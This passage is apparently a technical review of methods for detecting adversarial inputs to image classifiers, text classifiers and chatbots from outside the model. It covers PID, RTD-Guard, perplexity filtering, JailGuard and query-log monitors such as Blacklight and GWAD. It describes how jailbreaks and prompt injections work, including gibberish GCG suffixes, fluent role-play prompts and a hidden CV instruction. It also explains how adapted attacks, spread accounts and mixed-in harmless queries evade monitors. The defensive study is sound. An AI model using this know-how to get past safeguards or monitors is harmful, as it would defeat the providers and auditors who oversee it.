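| Square, 8/255 | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.946 |
| Triangle Attack | 0.882 | 0.836 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| VNI-FGSM, 16/255 | 0.748 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

PID does about equally well on strong and minimal attacks, because it measures neither the noise in the image nor the input's distance from the boundary. A4D, which doesn't use the examined model's answers, did much worse on C&W. The comparison is rough because the datasets and classifiers differ, but a single label from the examined model seems to help detection a great deal.

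The examined model's scores add nothing useful to PID. Han and colleagues tried three formulas that include them, and all did slightly worse than the label-only version on CIFAR-10. They did much worse when the examined model had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Such a model is less confident on all images, so its scores differ from the auxiliary model's even on clean ones. Two of the formulas fell to average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79, while the label-only version stayed at 0.99. Adversarial training also weakened feature squeezing and denoising, which averaged 0.64 and 0.71.

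These figures do not cover the examined model's ordinary mistakes. Han and colleagues attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, and the clean images in the comparison were probably the same ones. In normal use, an accurate auxiliary model's answer will also differ from the examined model's when the examined model misclassifies a clean image. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VGG19 had an accuracy of 74.19% and ViT-L/16 had 98.35%, so VGG19 was wrong and ViT-L/16 was right on at least 24% of clean test images. All of these images have a PID score above 0.5. For VGG19 with ordinary training, the share is at least 6%.

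A threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of all clean images would have to let most of the robust model's errors pass, along with any attacks with similar scores. An auditor may still want to know about the errors, but a PID alarm is better evidence of a wrong answer than of an attack. PID is also much weaker against an attacker who tries to fool both models at once.

The advice to choose an auxiliary model with a different design does not apply to every comparison. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of models trained for different tasks, and reports AUROCs above 0.85 for all pairs and above 0.95 for most. Pairs with similar architectures did best. An attack on one model carried over to the other but disturbed the two outputs inconsistently, and the detector looked for that inconsistency. In PID, both models classify the same picture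 into the same classes, so an attack that carries over can give them the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to detect.

### Shallow substitute models

Feldsar and colleagues train simple classifiers to imitate the model being examined. These include logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar images in its training data. An attack designed for a deep convolutional network may not fool these classifiers, or may push them towards a different class.

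To build the substitutes, the defender has the examined model label the training images, 60,000 of them for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After that, each new input needs one query. Feldsar and colleagues describe three ways to detect an attack:

- Prediction Deviation raises an alarm if the substitute and the examined model give different labels.
- Distance Deviation adds up the differences between their scores, using the same formula as feature squeezing, and compares the sum with a threshold.
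- Confidence Drop raises an alarm if the substitute has low confidence in its own answer.

An outsider could not obtain many of their best results, because the substitutes took the examined network's internal activations as input. This includes all of their CIFAR-10 results, since substitutes trained on the images themselves were too inaccurate to use. Confidence Drop would appeal to an outsider because a substitute that works from the image needs no query for a new input, but on Fashion-MNIST the method worked well only with activations.

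Prediction Deviation worked with ordinary images and labels. The best combination on MNIST used k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression, and raised an alarm only if both disagreed with the examined model. It caught 91.35% of successful adversarial inputs, with 2.45% false alarms. It caught 92.91% for C&W, 93.63% for DeepFool and about 89% for PGD, but 72.41% for FGSM at the smallest budget tested. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar combination caught 88.93% overall, with 6.53% false alarms. It caught between 85% and 91% of PGD inputs and 90.06% of C&W inputs, while feature squeezing caught 42.88% of C&W inputs. Its worst result was 38.28%, for an attack that brightened the whole picture evenly.

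A label comparison has no threshold to adjust. Its false-alarm rate is how often the substitutes disagree with the examined model on clean images, and the defender can lower it only by improving the substitutes or requiring more of them to disagree. Prediction Deviation also misses most failed attacks. On MNIST, it flagged 6.69% of altered images that had not fooled the examined model, while feature squeezing flagged 94.76%. This is harmless if the operator cares only about wrong answers, but it leaves the operator with little warning of an attacker who is still experimenting.

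### Reconstruction

Squeezers remove detail by fixed rules. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because the VAE is trained only on clean images, it should rebuild them well and attacked images less accurately.

The detector passes the original and rebuilt images through a classifier and measures the difference between the activations inside it, rather than comparing the images pixel by pixel. One version of the VAE works on pixel values. Another works on frequencies, using a Fourier transform to divide the image into waves of different widths. It rebuilds either the waves' amplitude (their strength) or their phase (their position).

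"Black-box" in the paper's title refers to the attacker, who prepares the attack on a substitute model. The basic version of the detector needs white-box access because it reads the examined model's activations. The "online" version uses activations from a separate pretrained network and never queries the examined model.

The online version also performed better. On CIFAR-10, the amplitude detector had an average AUROC of 0.83, against 0.78 for the basic version. Its AUROC was about 0.92 for attacks prepared on ordinary substitute models, but only 0.73 when the substitute was a single adversarially trained model and 0.65 when it was an adversarially trained ensemble. Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness of older detectors to their reliance on the examined model, and the gain from removing that reliance supports this explanation.

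Their test procedure still trains each detector on attacks against the examined model, and the published figures do not show how much accuracy a detector would lose if it were trained on attacks against a substitute model. The denoising detector that Han and colleagues tested does not need this training, only a threshold on the change in scores. It also uses public diffusion models, and its AUROC averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on ImageNet for classifiers with ordinary training.

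### Queries, outputs and data compared

The table covers the versions closest to what an outsider could use. The results come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Queries per input | Output needed | What the defender needs to build it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 with three squeezers | Scores | Clean images for the threshold | ImageNet AUROC: C&W 0.925, PGD at 8/255 0.245 |
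| Random perturbations | 51 | Scores | Clean and attacked images for the SVM | ImageNet AUROC: C&W 0.869, BIM 0.919 |
| PID with ViT-L/16 | 1 | Label | A classifier for the same classes; clean images for the threshold | ImageNet AUROC: C&W 0.982, PGD at 8/255 0.985 |
| PID with CLIP | 1 | Label | Class names; clean images for the threshold | ImageNet AUROC: C&W 0.939, PGD at 8/255 0.959 |
| Shallow substitutes, labels only | 1, after 60,000 for training | Label | 60,000 images | Fashion-MNIST detection rate: C&W 90%, PGD 85–91% |
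| Reconstruction, online version | 0 | None | Clean images for the VAE, a pretrained network and attacked images | CIFAR-10 AUROC: 0.65–0.93, depending on the attacker's model |

For an auditor who pays for each query, the number of queries can determine which method to use. Screening 10,000 images takes 10,000 queries with PID and 510,000 with random perturbations. The random perturbation method also sends 51 nearly identical images in a row, which looks much like an attack, so a provider that monitors queries might block the auditor.

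PID and the shallow substitutes need fewer queries because a second model does part of the work, but someone has to train that model. Feldsar and colleagues trained theirs on the examined model's whole training set. Han and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10 before using it on that dataset. A defender who lacks the original training data therefore needs another large collection of images from the same domain, which the examined model can label at one query per image.

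A public pretrained model removes this requirement if it already covers the examined model's classes. For ImageNet, Han and colleagues could download a pretrained ViT-L/16. CLIP covers many more cases because it can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. Using CLIP with no training on either dataset, PID reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 on ImageNet.

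Both datasets show everyday subjects such as animals and vehicles, which are common in CLIP's training data. A short caption may not describe the classes of a model that grades cracks in turbine blades, and CLIP's mistakes on such images would cause false alarms. Han and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem on ImageNet and attribute CLIP's weaker results there to its lower accuracy on clean images.

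The public model must also differ enough from the examined one. The provider may have built its classifier on CLIP itself, and an attack on the classifier could then also fool the public model. An auditor who sees only labels cannot check this directly. Using two public models with different designs would reduce the risk, and it would take no extra queries to the examined model because both run on the auditor's own computer.

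## How are adversarial texts and prompts detected from outside?

Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or words. The perturbation budget ε that limits image attacks has no direct equivalent in text. Attackers who target a text classifier usually try to preserve the meaning instead, by swapping a few words for near-synonyms. If the result reads naturally, a person has no more reason to suspect it than they would a photograph with faint noise.

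A detector can look for words that don't fit their context. It can also disturb the input, but this is riskier with text than with images, because losing one word can reverse a sentence, while a slight blur rarely changes what a photograph shows. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that deleting "not" changes the meaning far more than deleting "a".

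### RTD-Guard: finding the swapped words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, describe a detector for text classifiers, such as a model that sorts news items by topic. It relies on ELECTRA, a public language model whose developers trained it on replaced-token detection. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, one network replaced about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell which tokens were replacements. An attacker who swaps words leaves similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

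1. The discriminator gives each token in the text a probability of being a replacement.
2. The defender masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which means putting a neutral placeholder in their place.
3. The defender sends the original text x and the masked text x_m to the examined classifier. These are the only two queries.
4. The score is S = (f_c(x) − f_c(x_m))², where c is the class that the classifier chose for x and f_c is its confidence in that class. The default threshold is 0.09, a shift in confidence of 0.3.

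One published example is a news item about an e-mail scam aimed at the police. The classifier labeled the original "Sci/Tech" with a confidence of 0.97. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier switched to "World" with confidence 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", the first part of "leiter" and an unaltered "chief" from earlier in the text, and the classifier returned to "Sci/Tech" with confidence 0.96. That leaves at most 0.04 for "World", so S is at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold. If masking lowered an unaltered item's confidence from 0.97 to 0.90, S would be 0.0049.

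Most readers would notice "hoax battalion leiter", so attacks that produce more natural text are a harder test. Zhu and colleagues used four attacks against a classifier trained from BERT, a widely used language model. TextFooler and PWWS replace important words with synonyms. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, and TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for fluency and grammar. The table gives detection rates on AG-News, a set of news items on four topics, at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

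| Detector | Needs the weights | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | No | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| FGWS: replaces rare words with common synonyms | No | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| WDR: deletes each word in turn | No | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| MLE: density of the model's features | Yes | 78.3% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| RDE: a more robust density estimate | Yes | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
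| GradMask: masks words with large gradients | Yes | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| RTD-Guard | No | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

On film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of attacked texts. Another detector beat it only on the TF-adj attack on IMDB, where RDE caught 98.7%. WDR comes close in many of the tests, but it needs attacked texts for training and about one query per word, or about 160 for a typical IMDB review.

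GradMask works much like RTD-Guard but uses gradients to choose which words to mask, and access to the weights gave it no overall advantage. Zhu and colleagues explain that gradients indicate which words matter most to the classification. In a clean review, those are words such as "excellent", and masking several of them can cause a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA rates as most out of place in clean text are typically names, rare terms and connecting words, which matter less to the classification.

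The result for BAE is surprisingly good, given that BAE picks words to suit the context. ELECTRA's training may explain this, because the replacement words it trained on also came from a language model filling gaps in text. Words chosen by a careful human writer could be harder to detect. All four attacks swap words, so the results don't cover misspellings or rewritten sentences. A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be too high for many uses.

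RTD-Guard, like feature squeezing, needs the classifier's scores, and with labels alone it would miss smaller shifts. A hosted classifier might also treat the placeholder as an ordinary word. Deleting the suspicious tokens instead avoids this and worked almost as well, with detection rates of 96.2% to 97.6% on AG-News. Other languages need their own discriminators.

### Perplexity filtering

Attacks on chatbots and other large language models are often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions hidden in material the model processes for someone else, such as a CV. RTD-Guard doesn't directly apply to these attacks because the attacker doesn't need to start from a clean text and the model answers in free text without class scores.

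Some jailbreaks end in a string of gibberish that an optimisation program has found. GCG, which follows the gradients of an open model, is the best-known program of this kind. Perplexity filtering detects such strings by measuring how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives to each token after reading those before it. Suppose that a phrase has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is 0.004 to the power −1/4, or about 4. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above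 1,000.

A long, ordinary request can hide a short adversarial suffix from a filter that scores the whole prompt. If 180 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and 20 have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately, such as ten tokens at a time. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that both versions caught every prompt the optimiser produced, and that filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

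The false-alarm rate can be far higher if the threshold is set using unsuitable text. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the threshold using a standard list of harmful requests. The filter caught 99.43% of the 4,000 attacks, but its precision of 41.29% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the 6,000 ordinary prompts. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using prompts like those the system receives in normal use.

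No perplexity threshold reliably separates fluent attacks from harmless requests. A role-play scenario or an invented emergency can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, with perplexity just as low. In tests by Lin and colleagues on Vicuna-13B, an open model, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 3%. The filter left the rate unchanged at 69% for PAIR and 75% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which both use a language model to write readable prompts.

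Pratap and colleagues found that a filter detected none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. They report 3,000 records, but these count each prompt once for every combination of six models and five thresholds, so the evidence is smaller than that number suggests. Still, a filter that misses all 100 prompts is little use against attacks of this kind.

### Comparing answers to altered prompts

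JailGuard applies to prompts the idea behind feature squeezing, that an attack often fails after a small change to the input. It works as follows:

1. The defender makes eight altered copies of the prompt. The default mix inserts punctuation, inserts a short string at random points (more often in the most important sentences), or translates the prompt into another language and back.
2. The examined model answers each copy.
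3. A public language tool turns each answer into a vector, and the detector computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. The detector divides each answer's similarities by their sum, so that they form a distribution Qᵢ. It then compares the distributions of every two answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log(Qᵢ(k)/Qⱼ(k)), which is 0 if they are identical.
5. The detector raises an alarm if any divergence reaches 0.02, or if the model refused every copy.

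In an example with three answers instead of eight, the first two are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The distributions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the first two and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the third. The largest divergence is 0.22, which raises an alarm. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the largest divergence would be 0.005 and there would be no alarm.

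Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model, through its API, with attacks split evenly between jailbreaks and prompt injections. JailGuard caught 86.10% of the attacks, and its precision of 80.58% implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%. SmoothLLM, an earlier method that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers, caught at most 44.98%. JailGuard's figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data, then reported results for the whole set.

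If a jailbreak works equally well in all eight copies, the answers may be too similar to trigger detection. A harmless request for a short poem could trigger it by producing eight quite different poems.

Many fluent attacks seem to survive small alterations. In the tests by Pratap and colleagues, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate of the 100 jailbreaks from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1 but raised it from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. Paraphrasing raised it on both models. The other four models had refused every prompt without any defence. These tests don't show how well JailGuard would do, because SmoothLLM's majority vote discards a minority of refusals that JailGuard could detect as a divergence.

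Lin and colleagues search for alterations that trigger a refusal instead of altering the prompt at random. They feed the prompt to an open substitute model and shift the internal representations of a few tokens, usually including the last, until the substitute refuses to answer. They then convert the shifted representations to the nearest real words and send the altered prompts to the closed model. If the closed model refuses any of them, the detector flags the original prompt.

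| Closed model | PAIR, one altered prompt | PAIR, many | AutoDAN-Turbo, one altered prompt | AutoDAN-Turbo, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 71% | 18% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 27% | 83% | 22% | 76% |

These detection rates are hard to judge because Lin and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the closed models. With direct access to open models, the method flagged 0 to 2% of ordinary prompts, but sending many altered copies of a prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. If each altered copy of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of being refused, sending 20 copies would cause a false alarm 18% of the time.

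### Which of these can an auditor run alone?

An auditor can run all of these methods without the provider's help, as long as the API returns what the method needs.

| Method | Queries per input | Output needed | What the auditor supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 2 | Class scores | ELECTRA and texts for setting the threshold |
| Perplexity filtering | 0 | None | An open language model and ordinary prompts |
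| Guard model | 0 | None | A public guard model |
| JailGuard | 8 | Text | A program that alters prompts and a tool for comparing answers |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 1 for each altered prompt | Text | The weights of an open language model |

Computing perplexity with the examined model itself requires access that a closed model may not offer. For this reason, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests a perplexity filter only on Llama-3-8B, an open model. An auditor can substitute any open language model, because most of them assign gibberish a low probability.

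A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. A guard model with a low false-alarm rate can still miss many attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 4% of ordinary prompts but caught only 18% to 49% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. GuardReasoner, which reasons about each prompt before labelling it, caught 65% to 76% but flagged 24% to 38% of ordinary prompts. Guard models that look for harmful content can also miss prompt injections that contain none, such as an instruction to give a CV a good review.

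### How a provider's own filters confuse the result

Providers often place filters, or guardrails, around a model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, distinguishes those that check the prompt, the model's internal state or the finished answer. When a filter blocks something, it returns a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". The model may refuse in much the same words, so an auditor often can't tell whether the filter or the model stopped the request.

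This matters most for methods that rely on refusals. JailGuard raises an alarm if a filter blocks all eight of its copies, even if the model would have answered them consistently. It also raises an alarm if the filter blocks only some copies, perhaps because the inserted characters look suspicious, since the answers then diverge. Either can happen with a harmless prompt. The detection rate therefore depends on both the model and the filter, so it can change when the provider updates only the filter. Sending altered copies of harmless prompts would at least show how often the alterations cause refusals.

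Filters also affect which attacks end up in a test. Researchers commonly keep only jailbreaks that succeeded, and on a filtered service these are the ones the filter missed. A perplexity filter tested on them may therefore look weak because the provider has already blocked the gibberish it would catch. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem, in which the APIs' safety constraints cut short many runs on Claude and some GPT models and prevented a full comparison.

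Testing an open model on the auditor's own computer avoids the hidden filters, but the results may not apply to a hosted version of the same model. Pratap and colleagues note that local models run without the moderation and abuse detection that providers add to their APIs. These filters may block an attack that succeeds locally, and a detector may raise different false alarms on the two systems.

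## Can an attack be caught from the record of queries?

An attacker without the model's weights often has to send hundreds or thousands of inputs before one works. A service that records its queries can look for signs of this search instead of judging each input separately, and may detect the attack before it succeeds.

### Why attack queries resemble one another

An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it by trial. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.900 for "cat". The attacker adds a faint random pattern and the score falls to 0.897. Subtracting the pattern from the original instead raises the score to 0.903, so adding the pattern helps the attack. NES, a common attack of this kind, combines several such trials into an estimate of the gradient, uses it to change the photograph slightly, and repeats.

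If the service returns only labels, the attacker must estimate each score from the labels of many nearby images. One NES step then takes 4 × 50 = 200 queries with the default settings described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking the label each time.

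Both attacks send long runs of nearly identical images. In the label-only version of NES, an image and its 50 trial copies were an average Euclidean distance of 0.032 apart, with pixel values from 0 to 1. By comparison, only about one in a thousand CIFAR-10 training images had 50 neighbours within an average distance of 5.07.

### Stateful detection

A stateful detector remembers earlier inputs. The one that Chen and colleagues designed keeps a separate record for each account:

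1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each incoming image into 256 numbers.
2. The monitor measures the distance from the new encoding to each earlier one from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The operator clears the record and closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries.

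The encoder is there because a slight rotation or change in brightness can greatly alter the pixel values. Chen and colleagues trained it to minimise

L = ‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − c‖²)

where a and a′ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy, and b and c are those of two different images. The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes different images apart until they are a distance m from each other.

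Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that a user who sent all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in random order would set off false alarms on 0.1% of them, or about 50 images. The service would close an honest user's account at the first alarm. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

NES took an average of 325,200 queries to succeed and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. After each alarm, the monitor needs 50 queries to refill its record and one more to trigger the next alarm, so it caught the attacks at almost every opportunity. Both attacks still succeeded every time because the experiment let the attacker continue with a new account after each alarm. The defence therefore relies on accounts being expensive to open.

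Each encoding takes up 512 bytes, so a million queries need about 0.5 GB. Searching the record is slower than storing it. In a later test with a million stored CIFAR-10 images, the search took about 240 times as long as running the classifier. That test pooled the queries from all accounts, and most individual accounts would have much shorter records.

### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those from all accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. To make this fast enough, they replace the encoder with a fingerprint:

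1. Blacklight rounds the pixel values in steps of 50, which removes most very small changes.
2. It arranges the values in a single line and moves a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 windows.
3. A one-way hash function, combined with a secret random value, turns each window into a number that looks random. Identical windows always give the same number, but nobody can easily work back from the number to the pixels.
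4. Blacklight sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of them also appear in any one stored fingerprint, the operator rejects the query.

Changing one rounded value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, which on average replaces about 0.33 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes (50 × 20 / 3,053). Two unrelated photographs share few windows, so their fingerprints barely overlap.

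Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes and a million of them take less than 2 GB. A lookup table finds the matches without searching the whole record. Checking a query against 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time hardly grew with the size of the record.

The table compares the two monitors on CIFAR-10. HSJA is a faster relative of the Boundary Attack, and ECO searches without estimating a gradient. The attacker could send up to 100,000 queries and continued the attack after each alarm.

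| Attack | Queries to first alarm: stateful detection | Queries to first alarm: Blacklight | Attack queries flagged: stateful detection | Attack queries flagged: Blacklight | Attack success: stateful detection | Attack success: Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
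| ECO | 53 | 2 | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Stateful detection clears its record after every alarm, so it can flag at most about one query in 51, or 2%. This rule, rather than a failure to detect similar queries, explains its low share of flagged queries. But the service answers every unflagged query, and those answers were enough for most of the attacks to succeed.

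In the 2022 final version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues tested eight attacks. Blacklight detected seven of them within 2 to 9 queries and the eighth, the Boundary Attack, in fewer than 50 on average. In the earlier tests, the false-alarm rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 to 15 hashes raised that rate to 0.74% on CIFAR-10.

### Mind the Gap

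GWAD, the detector in *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), calculates the difference between successive queries, δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. It then calculates DS, the cosine similarity between each difference and the one before it.

For an image with only three pixel values, (100, 100, 100), an attacker using HSJA tests one random pattern after another and might send the queries (110, 100, 100), (100, 110, 100) and (100, 100, 110). The differences between successive queries are (−10, 10, 0) and (0, −10, 10), so DS is −100 / (√200 × √200) = −0.5. NES tests each pattern with both signs, so its queries might be (110, 100, 100), (90, 100, 100) and (100, 110, 100). The differences are then (−20, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0), and DS is −200 / (20 × √200), or about −0.71. These DS values recur constantly in a real attack because random patterns with thousands of values are nearly always at right angles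 to each other and similar in length.

A single DS value can't identify an attack. Unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs also have an average DS of about −0.49, but their values are widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. GWAD therefore makes a histogram of the last 256 values, and a small neural network classifies it as ordinary traffic or one of six attacks. Park and colleagues trained the network on attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier and simulated ordinary traffic with random numbers, so they needed no records from real users.

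GWAD detected the six attacks in at least 99.42% of checks, on classifiers not used in its training. It also detected two new attacks every time, although one, QEBA, is a variant of HSJA. On the Boundary Attack, its detection rate was 99.98%, compared with 23.96% for Blacklight. Li and colleagues had measured 68.8% for Blacklight, but their attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, while the attacker in the newer test could aim for any wrong class.

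The basic version of GWAD needs to store only the last two images and 256 values for each stream of queries, and the work per query doesn't grow with the length of the record. A full histogram takes 258 queries, but even with a window of 16, GWAD detected the HSJA and Sign-Flip attacks in at least 99.4% of checks.

Park and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless images, including some that resemble one another:

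| Harmless images | Blacklight | GWAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 0% |
| Infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Heads from successive film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

Shuffled benchmark images are therefore a poor test for a service that receives video. A security camera pointed at an empty corridor also sends thousands of nearly identical images, so an operator would have to test the monitor on such traffic before letting it reject queries.

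GWAD also works only if the attacker's queries arrive more or less in sequence. When Park and colleagues mixed in ten harmless queries for every attack query, the detection rate fell to 0.12% or less. Other customers' queries could have the same effect if the operator put all accounts into one stream. A modified version first discards queries that don't resemble any of the last 100, which restored detection to over 99%. But on a busy service, the last 100 queries may cover less than a second, so the attacker's previous query may already be gone. Records of up to 1,000 queries worked about as well in the tests, but a large service might need a much longer record, or a separate one for each account.

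### Who can use the record

The operator of a service can run all three monitors, because every query passes through its computers. An auditor can run them later if the operator hands over the logs. GWAD requires the images in their original order, and stateful detection requires either images or encodings, grouped by account. An auditor could look for matching queries using Blacklight's fingerprints alone, but only within one storage period, because the secret value changes whenever the operator clears the record. An outsider who sees only single inputs can't use any of these methods.

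An auditor who uses the random-perturbation detector of Huang and colleagues sends just enough queries for each image, 51, to set off stateful detection.

A firm with a licensed binary can record every input, but an attacker who has the weights can prepare the attack elsewhere, and so can a dishonest participant in federated learning. The record may then contain only the finished adversarial input.

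### Attacks that leave little or no trail

An attacker who prepares an input on a substitute model sends the target only the finished input. If the attacker downloaded the substitute or trained it on other data, there are no earlier queries to find. Training a substitute on the target's own answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, does put queries in the record. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that these queries are also highly similar, so a monitor might catch the attacker during training.

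Chen and colleagues suggest combining their monitor with a classifier trained on attacked images from several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of FGSM inputs prepared on a substitute model from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. This option requires the ability to retrain the model.

Some attacks need very few queries. The Square Attack took a median of 11 queries against ResNet-50, so half of those attacks would finish before stateful detection had the 50 earlier queries it needs. Blacklight could respond in time if it recognised the second or third query, but the eight attacks used to test it did not include Square. Square also needs the model's scores, and Chen and colleagues tested stateful detection only on a service that returned labels.

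Spreading queries over many accounts defeats a monitor that examines each account separately, because no single account has to send enough similar queries to trigger an alarm. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing queries regardless of which account sent them.

### When attackers adapt their queries

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries. The most successful version of NES found an adversarial input in 76% of attempts and set off an average of 97 alarms, about a third as many as the ordinary Boundary Attack. The researchers concluded that such attackers could weaken the monitor but not defeat it.

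Similarity monitors did much worse in later tests. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted six attacks to evade these monitors, including Blacklight, and raised some success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%. Park and colleagues repeated part of this work and found that the adapted NES attack succeeded 98% of the time against Blacklight but never against GWAD. An adapted Square Attack succeeded 96% of the time against Blacklight and 5% against GWAD.

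Feng and colleagues had designed these attacks to defeat monitors that compare images, so GWAD's good results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who targets it. Park and colleagues did test some attacks aimed at GWAD. It withstood changes to the random patterns, but not large numbers of harmless queries mixed in with the attack. The modified version handled the added queries, but it relies on its own similarity check, which a different disguise might defeat.

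In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose another response, a monitor that links each new query to related earlier ones in a graph and checks the whole group for signs of an attack. They report that it outperformed earlier monitors on both ordinary and adapted attacks in tests with six attacks and four datasets.

### Can the record reveal attacks that the image hides?

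Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured how well attacks that use a model's scores avoid detection. They compared Square, two versions of SimBA (which tests small changes one at a time), and their own attack, ECLIPSE. They trained an SVM to tell attacked images from clean ones by their frequency spectra, using 150 samples per attack. They also compressed the attacked images as JPEGs and asked 127 people to rate how altered various images looked.

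| Attack | AUROC from the spectrum | Lost less than 0.05 confidence after JPEG compression | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 18.67% | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 2.00% | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 1.33% | 82.34% |
| Square | 0.96 | 15.33% | 8.94% |

No attack was hard to detect in every way. People rarely noticed SimBA-DCT, but compression weakened nearly all of its images. Square was easy to detect by eye and from the spectrum. ECLIPSE left no sign in the spectrum, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, far more than Blacklight usually needs to raise an alarm. A query monitor might therefore catch an attack that a detector working from single images would miss. However, Panebianco and colleagues didn't test a query monitor, and they note that adapted attacks can evade them.

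### Privacy and storage time

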